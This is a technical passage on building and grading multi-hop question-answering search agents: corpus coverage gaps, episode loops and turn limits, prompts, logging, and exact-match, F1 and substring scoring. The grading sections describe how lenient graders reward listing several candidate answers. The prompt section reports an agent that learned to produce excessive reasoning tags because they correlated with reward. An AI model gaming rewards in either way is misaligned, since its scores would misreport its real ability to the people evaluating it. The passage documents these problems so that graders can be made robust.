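The effect on training is easier to interpret. The same study added the missing documents to make a corpus called Wiki-fixed, then trained agents on each version and tested them under identical conditions. Agents trained on the original dump scored 2 to 6 points lower in exact match. When training used only questions answerable from both versions, the gap almost disappeared, with Search-R1 scoring 45.81% after training on the original dump and 46.09% after Wiki-fixed. This is good evidence that the missing documents caused the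 difference.

The gaps also changed which method looked best. Search-R1 came first on Wiki-fixed but third on the original dump, where several methods that differed clearly on Wiki-fixed scored almost the same. This makes sense, because when no agent can answer a question, only lucky guesses can separate their scores on it.

2WikiMultiHopQA is probably the worst affected. *ComposeRAG* (2025) reports that many of the dataset's questions cannot be answered from the 2018 dump, and it used an August 2019 dump for most of its experiments. Under a judge model, ComposeRAG scored 32.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with an 8-billion-parameter model and the 2018 dump, and 72.0% with a 72-billion-parameter model and the 2019 dump. The larger model surely explains much of the gain. But the same two changes raised the HotpotQA score by only 22 points, compared with 39 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, as one would expect if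 the 2018 dump lacked more of the articles that 2WikiMultiHopQA needs.

### How to measure coverage

Since published totals don't tell a builder how many questions are affected in a particular set-up, it is worth measuring this before training. The DetouR experiments by Chen and colleagues offer a useful definition. They count a question as covered only if the agent retrieved all its supporting passages. The same rule works for the corpus itself, and the two rates are linked:

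*share of questions with all passages retrieved = share with all passages in the corpus × share of those for which the agent retrieved them all*

No agent can exceed the first factor on the right, which falls quickly as questions require more passages. If a corpus had a 90% chance of containing each supporting passage, independently of the others, it would fully cover 81% of two-passage questions but only 66% of four-passage ones.

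For HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a builder can measure corpus coverage as follows:

1. List the title and text of every supporting passage for the validation questions.
2. Look up each title in the corpus, allowing for redirects and renamed articles.
3. Join all the 100-word passages of that article, because the dump can split a sentence between two of them.
4. Check whether the joined text contains the needed fact, using the marked sentences (HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA) or the sub-question answers (MuSiQue).
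5. Count the question as covered only if every fact is there, and report the share for each dataset and number of hops.
6. Read about 50 of the questions that failed, to see how many have the fact in other words or on another page.

String checks produce false alarms, and running the check on the original passages first gives a baseline to subtract. *ConRAG*, the method with the larger pools, ran a similar check on the supporting documents and found that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions had at least one link that no document supported. Those documents were all in the corpus, so a check on the 2018 dump would flag such questions even if the dump were complete.

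Bamboogle has no marked passages, but its 125 two-hop questions require only about 250 facts, which one person can look up by hand.

Incomplete evidence can greatly reduce accuracy. *Toryx Stratum* (2026) tested a system that selects passages before answering, using 300 MuSiQue questions. The system scored 64.5% exact match when its selection included every supporting passage and 12.7% when it did not. Harder questions are more likely to have incomplete selections, so not all of this difference comes from the missing text.

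A builder who finds many needed passages missing from the dump can add them or remove the affected questions. Adding them is better for training because it keeps all the questions and makes the dump only slightly larger. Either change makes the scores incomparable with results on the original dump, so it is best to report scores with and without the change. Leaving passages missing during training is the worst option because it rewards the agent for guessing when search can't find the evidence.

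### DR Tulu 2: practising on a simulated web

Live search avoids most coverage gaps, but it makes training slow and expensive. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published in December 2026, reports that one attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches and that a training run can produce about 10 million queries.

*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) replaces live search during training with a simulated web. Its framework, DR-Anything, starts from a corpus of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the corpus from each seed, then writes a question and a way to grade the answer. The framework then predicts what an agent answering the question would search for, fetches the matching pages from the web once and adds them to the corpus. The questions come from documents already in the corpus, so the date mismatch of the older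 datasets shouldn't arise.

The savings are enormous. These are the figures for training the same 4-billion-parameter model in both ways:

| | Live web | Simulated web |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees for training | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for search, per episode | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy afterwards on the live web | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Before training, the model scored 27.5%. The agent trained in simulation did at least as well on the real web as the one trained there. Its lead of 2.8 points is too small to show that simulation is better, but equal accuracy at less than a hundredth of the search cost is a strong argument for simulation. Earlier work had found that agents trained on local search did worse on the live web. The choice of pages probably explains part of the difference from that work, because with the same training questions, the expanded corpus gave better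 results than a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

In DR Tulu 2, training with a weaker retriever led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Jin, Yoon and colleagues. In those experiments, the agent trained with BM25 also searched more, but when both agents used Google on Bamboogle, it scored 49.6%, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with exact E5. That gap is only eight questions, and the tasks also differ. DR Tulu 2 allows up to 150 tool calls per episode, so persistence can help much more there than on a two-hop question. For the four datasets in this report, exact E5 remains the safer choice for training.

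## Running an episode: actions, search results and stopping rules

In the Search-R1 episode about the Curious perfume, the agent was allowed four actions. It used the third on an unnecessary search and the fourth to answer. Another search would have ended the episode without an answer, even though "McComb, Mississippi" was already in the agent's context. Limits like this affect scores on all four datasets, and papers set them differently.

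### ReAct: search, lookup and finish

ReAct's three actions, as Yao and colleagues defined them, resemble the way a person uses Wikipedia:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns the names of five similar ones.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like pressing Ctrl+F in a browser.
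- `finish[answer]` submits the answer and ends the episode.

Yao and colleagues made these tools weak on purpose because they wanted the model to reason in words about what to look for. But it takes two actions to reach a fact in the sixth sentence of an article, whereas a passage retriever could return it with one good query.

The lookup action also needs a corpus of whole articles. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct agent that searches with BM25. The agent can use lookup on HotpotQA but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue, because those two corpora consist of separate passages. Two scores for "ReAct" can therefore come from agents with different actions.

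### Search-R1: tags in the model's own text

Search-R1 has no separate tool interface. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, queries and final answer between different pairs of tags, and the environment scans the text for them. Jin and colleagues publish the loop as a 23-line algorithm:

1. **Lines 1–2:** Start with an empty transcript and an action count of zero.
2. **Line 3:** Repeat the steps below while the count is less than the budget, which is 4 in their experiments.
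3. **Lines 4–11:** Let the model write until it closes a search tag, closes an answer tag or ends its text. Add what it wrote to the transcript.
4. **Lines 12–15:** If the new text contains a query, send it to the retriever and add the results to the transcript, between tags of their own.
5. **Lines 16–17:** If it contains an answer instead, return the transcript and end the episode.
6. **Lines 18–20:** If it contains neither, add the message "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
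7. **Line 21:** Add one to the action count, whatever the action was.
8. **Lines 22–23:** Once the budget runs out, return the transcript as it stands.

A malformed action therefore counts toward the limit just as a search does. An agent that makes no mistakes can search three times and still answer, but a fourth search ends the episode without an answer. MuSiQue's four-hop questions have more hops than the agent has searches. The agent can still answer some of them, since one search may return two of the needed facts, but a failed query would leave it with too few searches.

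The error message is written in the first person, so it looks like the model's own thought, and it doesn't explain what went wrong. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), a blog post about retraining Search-R1, quotes a longer message from its run logs that also explains where to put a query. That version should help an untrained model more. The post also reports an agent that averaged 3.98 searches per question with a budget of three, and attributes such averages to turns that contain several queries. The published algorithm would not allow several queries in one turn, because the model stops writing as soon as it closes a search tag. The code probably differs from the algorithm, so it is the better guide for reproducing Search-R1.

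### Function calling in 2026

Several 2026 environments use function calling instead. The prompt includes a schema that formally describes each tool and its arguments. To search, the model writes a short structured record with the tool's name and arguments. Many recent models can already use this format because of their general training, and the environment can check the arguments before it runs the search.

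Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, give their HotpotQA agent one tool, `local_search(query, top_k)`. The agent can request from 1 to 50 passages and gets five by default. It submits its answer as ordinary text inside a LaTeX box command.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same tool and describes the rest of the environment in more detail. The agent receives a numbered list of titles and excerpts, with a notice if the environment has shortened anything. It can search or answer in a turn, but not both. If it does neither, the environment sends a short message telling it to continue searching or submit an answer. After the episode ends, the environment also reports whether the answer was correct, and the training method uses this result when it has the agent retry failed questions. A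 builder who copies this design should make sure the verdict never appears while the agent can still change its answer.

Zou and colleagues let the agent send up to four queries in one call, each up to 512 characters long, and the agent receives three passages per query. This suits comparison questions better than chained questions, though in a chain the agent can still try several wordings of a query at once. Each turn must contain exactly one call and no other text.

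### The loop in pseudocode

All of these interfaces fit the same loop, and only the parser and the messages need to change:

```
function run_episode(question):
    context = instructions + question
    log = [context]

    for turn = 1 to max_turns:
        if turn == max_turns and force_answer:
            notice = "No searches left. Give your final answer."
            context += notice
            log.add(notice)

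        output = model(context, max_action_tokens)
        context += output
        log.add(output)
        action = parse(output)

        if action is an answer:
            return action.text, log, "answered"
        if turn == max_turns:
            return none, log, "turn limit"

        if action is a search:
            results = retriever(action.queries, passages_per_query)
            log.add(results)
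            if results is an error:
                return none, log, "search error"
            message = shorten(results, max_characters)
        else:
            message = "Invalid action. Search again or give an answer."

        log.add(message)
        if tokens(context + message) + answer_reserve > max_tokens:
            return none, log, "token limit"
        context += message
```

The function returns the agent's answer unchanged, so that the grader can extract and normalise it separately. It also returns the reason the episode ended, because running out of turns and a retriever crash are different problems that would otherwise both look like wrong answers.

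These are the values that four recent set-ups use for HotpotQA:

| | Jin and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Terzolo and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Passages per query | 3 | 5 by default, up to 50 | 5 by default, up to 50 | 3 |
| Limit on results | 500 tokens | None reported | 1,200 characters per passage, 8,000 per call | 16,384 characters |
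| Turn limit | 4, including the answer | 5, including the answer | 5 | 5, including the answer |
| Token limit | 4,096 for the whole episode | 8,196 for the response | 4,096 for the response | 6,144 for the response |

### How much text the agent receives

Agents with the same number of turns can see very different amounts of evidence. A Search-R1 agent that runs three searches, with three passages per search, can see nine passages before it answers. Shi and colleagues' agent can see 20 at the default setting, and Zou and colleagues' agent can see 48 if it uses all four queries in each of four search turns.

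Seeing more passages can raise the score even if the queries are no better, but it doesn't always. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with one, three and five passages per query:

| Passages per query (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 32.8 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
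| 5 | 39.4 | 34.3 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 40.0 |

They suggest that one passage too often lacks the needed fact, while five include irrelevant text that distracts the model and discourages it from relying on search. Truncation could also explain some of the drop. Their set-up limits results to 500 tokens, which is enough for three 100-word passages, but five take up about 700. If they kept that limit for this comparison, the agent received only about half of the fourth passage and none of the fifth.

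This kind of error is easy to miss because the supporting passage would still appear in the retriever's log. Character limits can cause the same problem. Terzolo and colleagues' limit of 1,200 characters per passage rarely matters for 100-word passages, which have around 600 characters, but it would cut many passages in a corpus with longer ones. Their limit of 8,000 characters per call takes effect at about 13 passages. They warn the agent in the prompt that long results may be shortened and advise it to request fewer passages, which is good practice.

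### When an episode ends

Most episodes should end with an answer, and the limits stop those that don't. A tight turn limit lowers the score of an agent that searches well but needs many turns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews limited the turns of agents searching legal documents, both in training and in testing, and found that the agents did better with more turns. The effect is probably smaller on two-hop questions, which need only two or three searches.

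A limit of "five turns" can mean different things. Shi and colleagues and Zou and colleagues count the answer as a turn, which leaves four for searching. Terzolo and colleagues use a setting called `max_user_turns`. The name suggests that it counts the environment's messages instead of the model's, which could allow a fifth search. For their longer research task, with four tools and written reports, they raise the limits to ten turns and 16,384 response tokens. Zou and colleagues allow up to 200 turns when they test on open-web research questions.

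A token limit can end an episode before the turn limit does. This should be rare in Search-R1, where an episode can have 4,096 tokens, and four actions and three sets of results, at up to 500 tokens each, add up to at most 3,500. The environment of Terzolo and colleagues is stricter. Before adding a search result, it estimates the result's length at one token per three characters, plus 20 tokens, and ends the episode if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. A result of 8,000 characters counts as about 2,700 tokens, so two of them can't fit in one episode. English text usually has about four characters per token, so the estimate is usually too high, and some episodes will end even though the next result would have fitted. Shortening the result or asking for an answer would be better than ending the episode, because the agent may already have the evidence it needs.

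Malformed actions matter most for untrained models, which make more of them. The ReAct agent in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods* stops at the first output that breaks the required format, though its earlier searches still count in the retrieval results. An agent that makes a formatting mistake in 5% of its actions would make at least one mistake in 14% of episodes that need three actions. It would fail that 14% under the ReAct agent's rule, whereas under Search-R1's rule a single mistake would only use up the spare action.

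The builder must also decide whether to force an answer on the last turn. Neither Search-R1's published algorithm nor the stopping rules of Terzolo and colleagues do this, so an agent still searching on its last turn submits nothing. Forcing an answer recovers cases where the agent had found the fact but kept searching. It also adds lucky guesses, especially on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 31.2% of the answers are "yes" or "no". If a tenth of the episodes reached the limit, guessing on the yes/no questions among them would add about 1.6 percentage points to the score. Forcing an answer is still the better default for a test, as long as the log marks which answers were forced so readers can see the score with and without them.

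### What the prompt tells the agent

The Search-R1 prompt includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want", but the environment stops the agent after four actions. Zou and colleagues use the same sentence with a limit of five turns. An agent can learn the real limit only from its rewards during training, so when a paper compares trained and untrained agents, some of the gain from training may come from learning when to stop.

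Stating the limit in the prompt also changes behaviour. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* compares four pairs of 3-billion-parameter agents, with one agent in each pair trained on a prompt that stated the search limit. The biggest change was in an agent trained on HotpotQA with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its average number of searches fell from 3.98 to 1.80, and its average score on six datasets fell from 40.3% to 32.9%. In the other three pairs, stating the limit raised the average score by 0.3 to 1.6 points. All four agents trained with the stated limit averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 searches, so stating it seems to lead to about two searches, however many the agent would otherwise make. Four pairs are too few to show whether stating the limit helps in general, but a seven-point difference is a good reason to report the exact prompt.

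The prompt can also require the agent to write out its reasoning. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps by training Qwen2.5 models with two different prompts. The Search-R1 prompt requires written reasoning whenever new information arrives, while the other requires only searches and an answer. The training questions, retriever, algorithm and exact-match reward were the same for both.

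| Model and prompt (exact match, %) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning required | 36.1 | 38.6 | 16.3 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 7B, reasoning not required | 42.7 | 36.0 | 15.6 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
| 3B, reasoning required | 26.3 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 28.9 |
| 3B, reasoning not required | 28.2 | 27.2 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Removing the reasoning requirement raised the average by 1.9 points for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. With compulsory reasoning, the 7B agent eventually began to produce excessive reasoning tags, and its performance collapsed. In the ten training steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run. They conclude that the agent may have learned to add tags because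 the tags happened to coincide with success.

The results are good evidence that small models can do without compulsory reasoning on these questions, but weak evidence that compulsory reasoning harms them. The 7B agent did slightly better with it on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. None of the four Bamboogle scores is possible with 125 questions, but all are multiples of 1/64. This suggests that the evaluation covered only 64 questions and that the 7B agent's gain came from only three of them.

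Jin and colleagues reported averages of 43.1% and 30.3% for the original Search-R1 base models, with reasoning required. Both are higher than what Xu and colleagues got without requiring reasoning. Two attempts at the same recipe therefore differed by 2.8 points at 7B, which is more than the effect of the prompt.

A new prompt can account for much of a reported improvement. Xu and colleagues' system, Search-R1++, combines a new prompt with a different reward and training algorithm. It scores 44.2% with a 7B model, 3.9 points above their Search-R1 baseline, and about half of that gain came from the prompt.

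### What to log

Graders change more often than agents do, and running thousands of episodes again is expensive. A log should let someone else grade the same episodes without the model or the retriever. For each episode, it should contain:

- **The question:** its identifier, the dataset version, and all reference answers and aliases. Identifiers matter most when a test uses a sample. The code for *ReAct Prompting*, for instance, runs on 500 random HotpotQA validation questions, and nobody can regrade such a run without knowing which 500.
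- **The set-up:** the full prompt and tool schema, the model checkpoint, the sampling settings, the corpus and index, and every limit in the table of settings above.
- **Everything the model wrote:** the exact text of each turn, including malformed actions. A correct answer with a missing tag is recoverable only from this text.
- **Every search result, in two versions:** what the retriever returned, with passage identifiers and ranks, and what the agent received after truncation.
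- **The ending:** the reason, the number of turns and tokens used, and whether the environment forced the answer.
- **The grade:** the extracted answer, the score and the version of the grading code, in separate fields from the original text.

Saving search results is essential with a live search engine, and Zou and colleagues archive the raw responses for each episode of their open-web tests. With a fixed corpus, the passage identifiers would be enough in principle, but storing the text takes little space. A Search-R1 episode contains at most about 13,000 characters of model output and passages, so a log of all 7,405 HotpotQA validation questions would be around 100 megabytes.

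The builder can also use a complete log to work out how the agent would have scored with a lower turn limit. For a limit of three turns, for example, the builder counts only the answers given by the third turn and treats the other episodes as unanswered. This works only if the prompt didn't mention the limit and the environment didn't force answers, because otherwise the agent might have behaved differently under a lower limit.

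## Extracting the answer and computing exact match

When an episode ends, the grader has to find the answer in the agent's text, normalise it and compare it with the reference answer. A bug in any of these steps looks the same in the results as a wrong answer.

### Finding the answer

The prompt tells the agent how to mark its answer. Search-R1 uses a pair of answer tags, while Shi et al. and Terzolo et al. use the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a method for choosing which documents a model reads, uses the word "Answer:" and takes everything after it as the answer. Because nothing marks where the answer ends, any explanation the model adds after "McComb, Mississippi" becomes part of the answer, and exact match fails.

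A response can contain more than one marked answer, because a model may draft one, check it and then write another. Graders usually take the last one. *LOTAPO* (2026), a training method for search agents, takes the last complete answer block, so a block cut off by the token limit doesn't count. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing graders, also recommends using the last marker. This rule doesn't affect answers that a Search-R1 agent writes, because the environment ends the episode at the first closed answer tag. It matters more for Terzolo and colleagues, who accept a boxed answer anywhere in the response.

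Graders need to remove a reasoning model's thinking block before extracting the answer. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for an answer it considered but never submitted. *SEPAL* (2026), which combines the answers of several language models, removes each model's thinking block before it looks for an answer.

Nested braces complicate the extraction of boxed answers. If a model writes `\boxed{\text{McComb, Mississippi}}`, a simple pattern that stops at the first closing brace returns `\text{McComb, Mississippi`. NVIDIA recommends counting opening and closing braces to find the right end. The extractor also has to remove the `\text` wrapper, because the standard normaliser deletes the backslash and braces but keeps the word "text", leaving "textmccomb mississippi", which doesn't match.

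Some graders use other text when they find no marked answer. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses the last sentence of a HotpotQA response as the answer. This will rarely earn a point under exact match, since "She was born in McComb, Mississippi" doesn't match "McComb, Mississippi". It also makes an agent that ignored the format look like one that answered wrongly. *SEPAL* more usefully records an invalid parse. NVIDIA similarly suggests returning the extracted answer with every score, plus a field that records whether extraction worked.

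### The example answer in the prompt

The Search-R1 prompt, as Jin and colleagues print it, shows the agent the answer format by putting "xxx" between two answer tags. Other prompts use a real answer as the example, such as `\boxed{Beijing}` in *search test*, a Hugging Face set of test questions for search agents. If the grader searches the whole transcript, including the prompt, it will find the example too.

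A grader that takes the first match would extract "Beijing" from the prompt in every episode. Scores would fall to almost zero, so the builder would notice quickly. Taking the last match hides the problem, because agents that answer still get the right grade, but the grader records "Beijing" for every agent that ran out of turns. The answer rate, the share of episodes that end with an answer the grader can read, would be 100% however many agents failed to answer. An unanswered question would even score 1 if its reference answer were Beijing.

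One workaround is to require at least two matches, on the assumption that the first is the prompt's example. If someone removes the example or passes only the agent's text to the grader, a correct answer becomes the only match and scores 0.

Search results can cause the same problem because a web page may contain the word "Answer:" or a boxed formula. It is safest to extract the answer only from what the model wrote in its final turn.

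### The standard normaliser

Most graders for these datasets use a normaliser from the evaluation script for SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension dataset from Stanford. HotpotQA's script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, has the same four steps in the same order:

1. Change all letters to lowercase.
2. Delete the 32 ASCII punctuation characters. Nothing replaces them, so the two halves of a hyphenated word join up.
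3. Replace "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as separate words.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to one, and remove spaces at both ends.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. The scorer removes punctuation before articles, so "A.C. Milan" becomes "ac milan" and the band name "A-ha" becomes "aha". *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) lists these steps in the opposite order in its description of the scorer. Code written in that order would produce "c milan" and "ha", because the punctuation would still separate the "A" from the next letter and the normaliser would remove it as an article.

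Deleting punctuation can make different answers equal. "1.5 million" becomes "15 million", so an agent that is wrong by a factor of ten scores 1.

Removing articles also deletes the letter "a" where it isn't an article. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions about nutrition, found that the normaliser turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". Of its 911 reference answers, 67 contain a separate "a", and its creators plan to drop the step. The step is more useful for HotpotQA, which is in English, but it causes the same problem with names like Serie A, Italy's top football league. It also treats middle initials inconsistently, since "John A. Macdonald" matches "John Macdonald" but "George W. Bush" doesn't match "George Bush".

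Step 2 removes only ASCII punctuation, so the normaliser deletes straight apostrophes and hyphens but keeps curly apostrophes and the en dashes that Wikipedia uses in year ranges. As a result, "1939-1945" becomes "19391945" and doesn't match a reference written with an en dash. The normaliser also keeps accents, so "Rontgen" doesn't match "Röntgen".

*XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of HotpotQA, adds a Unicode clean-up called NFKC, which merges different encodings of the same character. For example, NFKC lets an "ö" stored as one character match an "o" followed by a separate accent, but it doesn't change curly apostrophes. Fixing those takes a replacement table for punctuation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which compares generated text with the original books, applies such a table after NFKC.

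### Exact match, token F1 and substring match

Write N(x) for a string x after normalisation. For one answer and one reference answer, the three scores are:

```
EM        = 1 if N(answer) = N(reference), otherwise 0

precision = shared words / words in N(answer)
recall    = shared words / words in N(reference)
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2 × shared words / (words in N(answer) + words in N(reference))

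substring = 1 if N(reference) appears inside N(answer), otherwise 0
```

F1 is 0 if the two strings share no words. When a question has aliases, the grader computes the score against each one and keeps the highest:

```
score(answer) = max over all references r of score(answer, r)
```

F1 counts repeated words separately. "New York, New York" has four words and shares two of them with "New York", so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) writes the shared words as an intersection, which a programmer could easily implement with sets. Sets ignore repeats, so the same answer would score 1.

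HotpotQA's script adds an exception that sets F1 to 0 if either normalised string is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the other is different. This prevents an answer like "no, both are not" from earning partial credit for sharing a word with "no", but it also gives a correct "Yes, both are" a score of 0. The exception doesn't affect exact match.

### Eleven pairs worked by hand

The F1 column below follows HotpotQA's script.

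| Agent's answer | Reference answer | After normalisation (answer / reference) | EM | F1 | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | Spider Man | spiderman / spider man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Schindler’s List (curly) | Schindler's List (straight) | schindler’s list / schindlers list | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A. C. Milan | A.C. Milan | c milan / ac milan | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| five | 5 | five / 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
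| March 12, 1958 | 12 March 1958 | march 12 1958 / 12 march 1958 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 12 March 1985 | 12 March 1958 | 12 march 1985 / 12 march 1958 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sir Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | sir alexander fleming / alexander fleming | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Yes, both are | yes | yes both are / yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Houston, Texas or McComb, Mississippi | McComb, Mississippi | houston texas or mccomb mississippi / mccomb mississippi | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
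| 15 million | 1.5 million | 15 million / 15 million | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The The | The The | (empty) / (empty) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A person would accept eight of these answers and reject only the wrong date, the wrong number and the one that names two cities. Exact match accepts only one of the eight, "The The", and also accepts the wrong number. These pairs are deliberately awkward, so they don't show how often exact match fails in practice. But several involve ordinary differences in spelling and dates, the kind of mismatch that Yao and colleagues found in many failed ReAct episodes.

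**Token F1** recovers some of these points, but it ignores word order and gives every word the same weight. The reordered date "March 12, 1958" gets full credit, but a wrong date can also score well. "12 March 1985" shares two of its three words with "12 March 1958", so it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67 despite being 27 years off. The correct answer "A. C. Milan" scores only 0.50, so no F1 threshold can accept it and reject the wrong date.

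**Substring match**, which papers also call cover exact match, accepts extra words around the reference answer. This suits agents that write "Sir Alexander Fleming" or answer in full sentences, but it also rewards listing candidates. The agent that answered "Houston, Texas or McComb, Mississippi" didn't choose between the two cities and still scored 1. Adding more cities can only raise its chance of a match, because wrong ones don't lower the score. F1 penalizes this, since each extra word lowers precision.

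A length limit reduces the problem. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* includes a separate format score that requires a HotpotQA answer to be at most 120 characters long. The answer with two cities has only 37 characters, so a limit meant to stop lists would have to be much tighter. Even then, yes/no questions would still be easy to exploit, because "yes or no" contains both answers.

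Substring match also ignores word boundaries unless the builder adds a check. If the reference answer is "no", the answer "Yes, as far as I know" scores 1, because "know" contains "no". If the two spellings of A.C. Milan in the table are swapped, the reference becomes "c milan", which appears inside the answer "ac milan", so the pair now matches when it didn't before. Requiring the match to start and end at a word boundary prevents the false match on "no", but it also rejects the A.C. Milan answer, which matched only by luck.

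If the correct answer is the band The The, normalisation removes both words and leaves an empty string. Such answers are rare, but they expose a bug. A prediction of "The The" gets an exact match score of 1 but a HotpotQA F1 of 0, because there are no words left to share. Under substring match, every prediction scores 1, since every string contains the empty string. An agent that never answered would also score 1 under exact match if the grader stored its missing answer as an empty string. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* gives empty strings a score of 1 only when both are empty, which makes F1 agree with exact match here. A builder still has to score missing answers 0 before comparing strings.

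### Aliases help, but only some datasets have them

A good list of aliases solves many of these problems without loosening the comparison. For example, "5" and "five" can both be accepted references, and neither matches "six". Of the four datasets, only MuSiQue came with aliases.

Questions in *search test*, which combines questions from seven sources, have from one to 230 reference answers. The first question asks who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and its only reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". An agent that answers "Wilhelm Röntgen" scores 0 under exact match and substring match, and 0.80 under F1.

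NVIDIA advises storing aliases as data, or generating them with explicit rules that a person can review, and warns against open-ended synonym replacement. Rules for number words and date formats are usually safe, but hyphens are harder to handle. Under the standard rule, "Spider-Man" matches "Spiderman" but not "Spider Man", and replacing hyphens with spaces would reverse this. The grader can try both rules and accept a match under either.

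Any such change makes scores higher than those in other papers, so it is best to report the standard exact match as well. *XHotpotQA*, for example, keeps the original normaliser for its older baseline results and labels them as legacy scores.

### Graders that share a name but not a rule

Two papers may both report "F1" or "exact match" and still grade the same answer differently. Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, a copy of the SQuAD grader, takes the highest score over all reference answers and has no exception for yes/no answers. HotpotQA's script has the exception but compares each answer with only one reference, so MuSiQue's answer aliases have no effect if the script is run on that dataset unchanged. PyTerrier, a library for retrieval experiments, uses HotpotQA's F1 with the exception and takes the maximum over references for both F1 and exact match,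 which is a sensible default for all four datasets.

The HotpotQA reward that Shi and colleagues and Terzolo and colleagues use shows how much a description can leave unclear. Both papers give 1 for an exact match, the F1 score if it is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. But Shi and colleagues describe the normalisation as lowercasing and tidying spaces, whereas Terzolo and colleagues also remove articles and punctuation. These are the scores that three answers would get if the code did exactly what each description states:

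| Grader | "12 March 1985" for "12 March 1958" | "Yes, both are" for "yes" | "McComb Mississippi" for "McComb, Mississippi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, standard normaliser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F1, SQuAD script | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1, HotpotQA script | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward in Shi and colleagues | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reward in Terzolo and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.50, or 0 with HotpotQA's exception | 1 |

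In the fourth row, a missing comma halves the score because "mccomb" and "mccomb," count as different words. Shi and colleagues say they follow Search-R1's evaluation, which removes punctuation, so their description may just be incomplete, but confirming that would require checking the code.

The threshold of 0.3 is also easy to reach. A single shared word is enough if the two strings have at most six words in total, as they do for most short answers. If the reference answer is "Britney Spears" and the agent names her sister, Jamie Lynn Spears, the answer scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.40, which is above the threshold.

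Average rewards of this kind are easy to mistake for accuracy, but they include partial credit. Shi and colleagues report an average reward of 0.56 on HotpotQA for their best 4-billion-parameter agent, which isn't directly comparable to the 43.3% exact match that Jin and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter one. An agent could reach 0.56 with exact matches on 40% of the questions, an average reward of 0.53 on another 30%, and zero on the rest.

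Function names can also be misleading. DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls, has an `answer_exact_match` function with a `frac` setting. At the default of 1.0, the function computes exact match. At any lower value, it accepts every answer whose F1 reaches that value, so with `frac=0.5` the answer "12 March 1985" counts as an exact match for "12 March 1958".

AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards*, part of the documentation for an agent-training library, has a larger mismatch between description and code. One reward is described as giving 0.1 for a wrong answer after using a tool and 1 for a correct answer, but the code below the description returns F1. The code also gives 0 unless the transcript contains at least two tool results, because it is written for agents that submit their answers through a tool. The documentation's usage example has only one tool result,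 so its correct answer, "Paris", would score 0.

Some papers use different scores for training and testing. *LOTAPO*, for example, trains on F1 and reports exact match. A paper should therefore name the score it uses for each. It should also state its yes/no rule and how it handles aliases, and link to the grading code.

Languages without spaces between words need another change. *Rank4Gen* counts shared characters instead of words for Chinese, and *XHotpotQA* does the same for Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Those F1 scores aren't comparable with English ones, since two unrelated answers are more likely to share a character than a word.

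### Tests to run before training

NVIDIA recommends testing near misses as well as correct answers, since a grader that accepts wrong answers gives misleading scores. These tests cover the cases above. Here `N` is the standard normaliser and `F1` follows HotpotQA's script, with the maximum over references:

```
# Extraction
extract(episode with no answer, example in prompt)    -> none
extract("\boxed{Houston}? No, \boxed{McComb}")        -> "McComb"
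extract("\boxed{\text{McComb, Mississippi}}")         -> "McComb, Mississippi"
extract("\boxed{McComb, Miss")                        -> none
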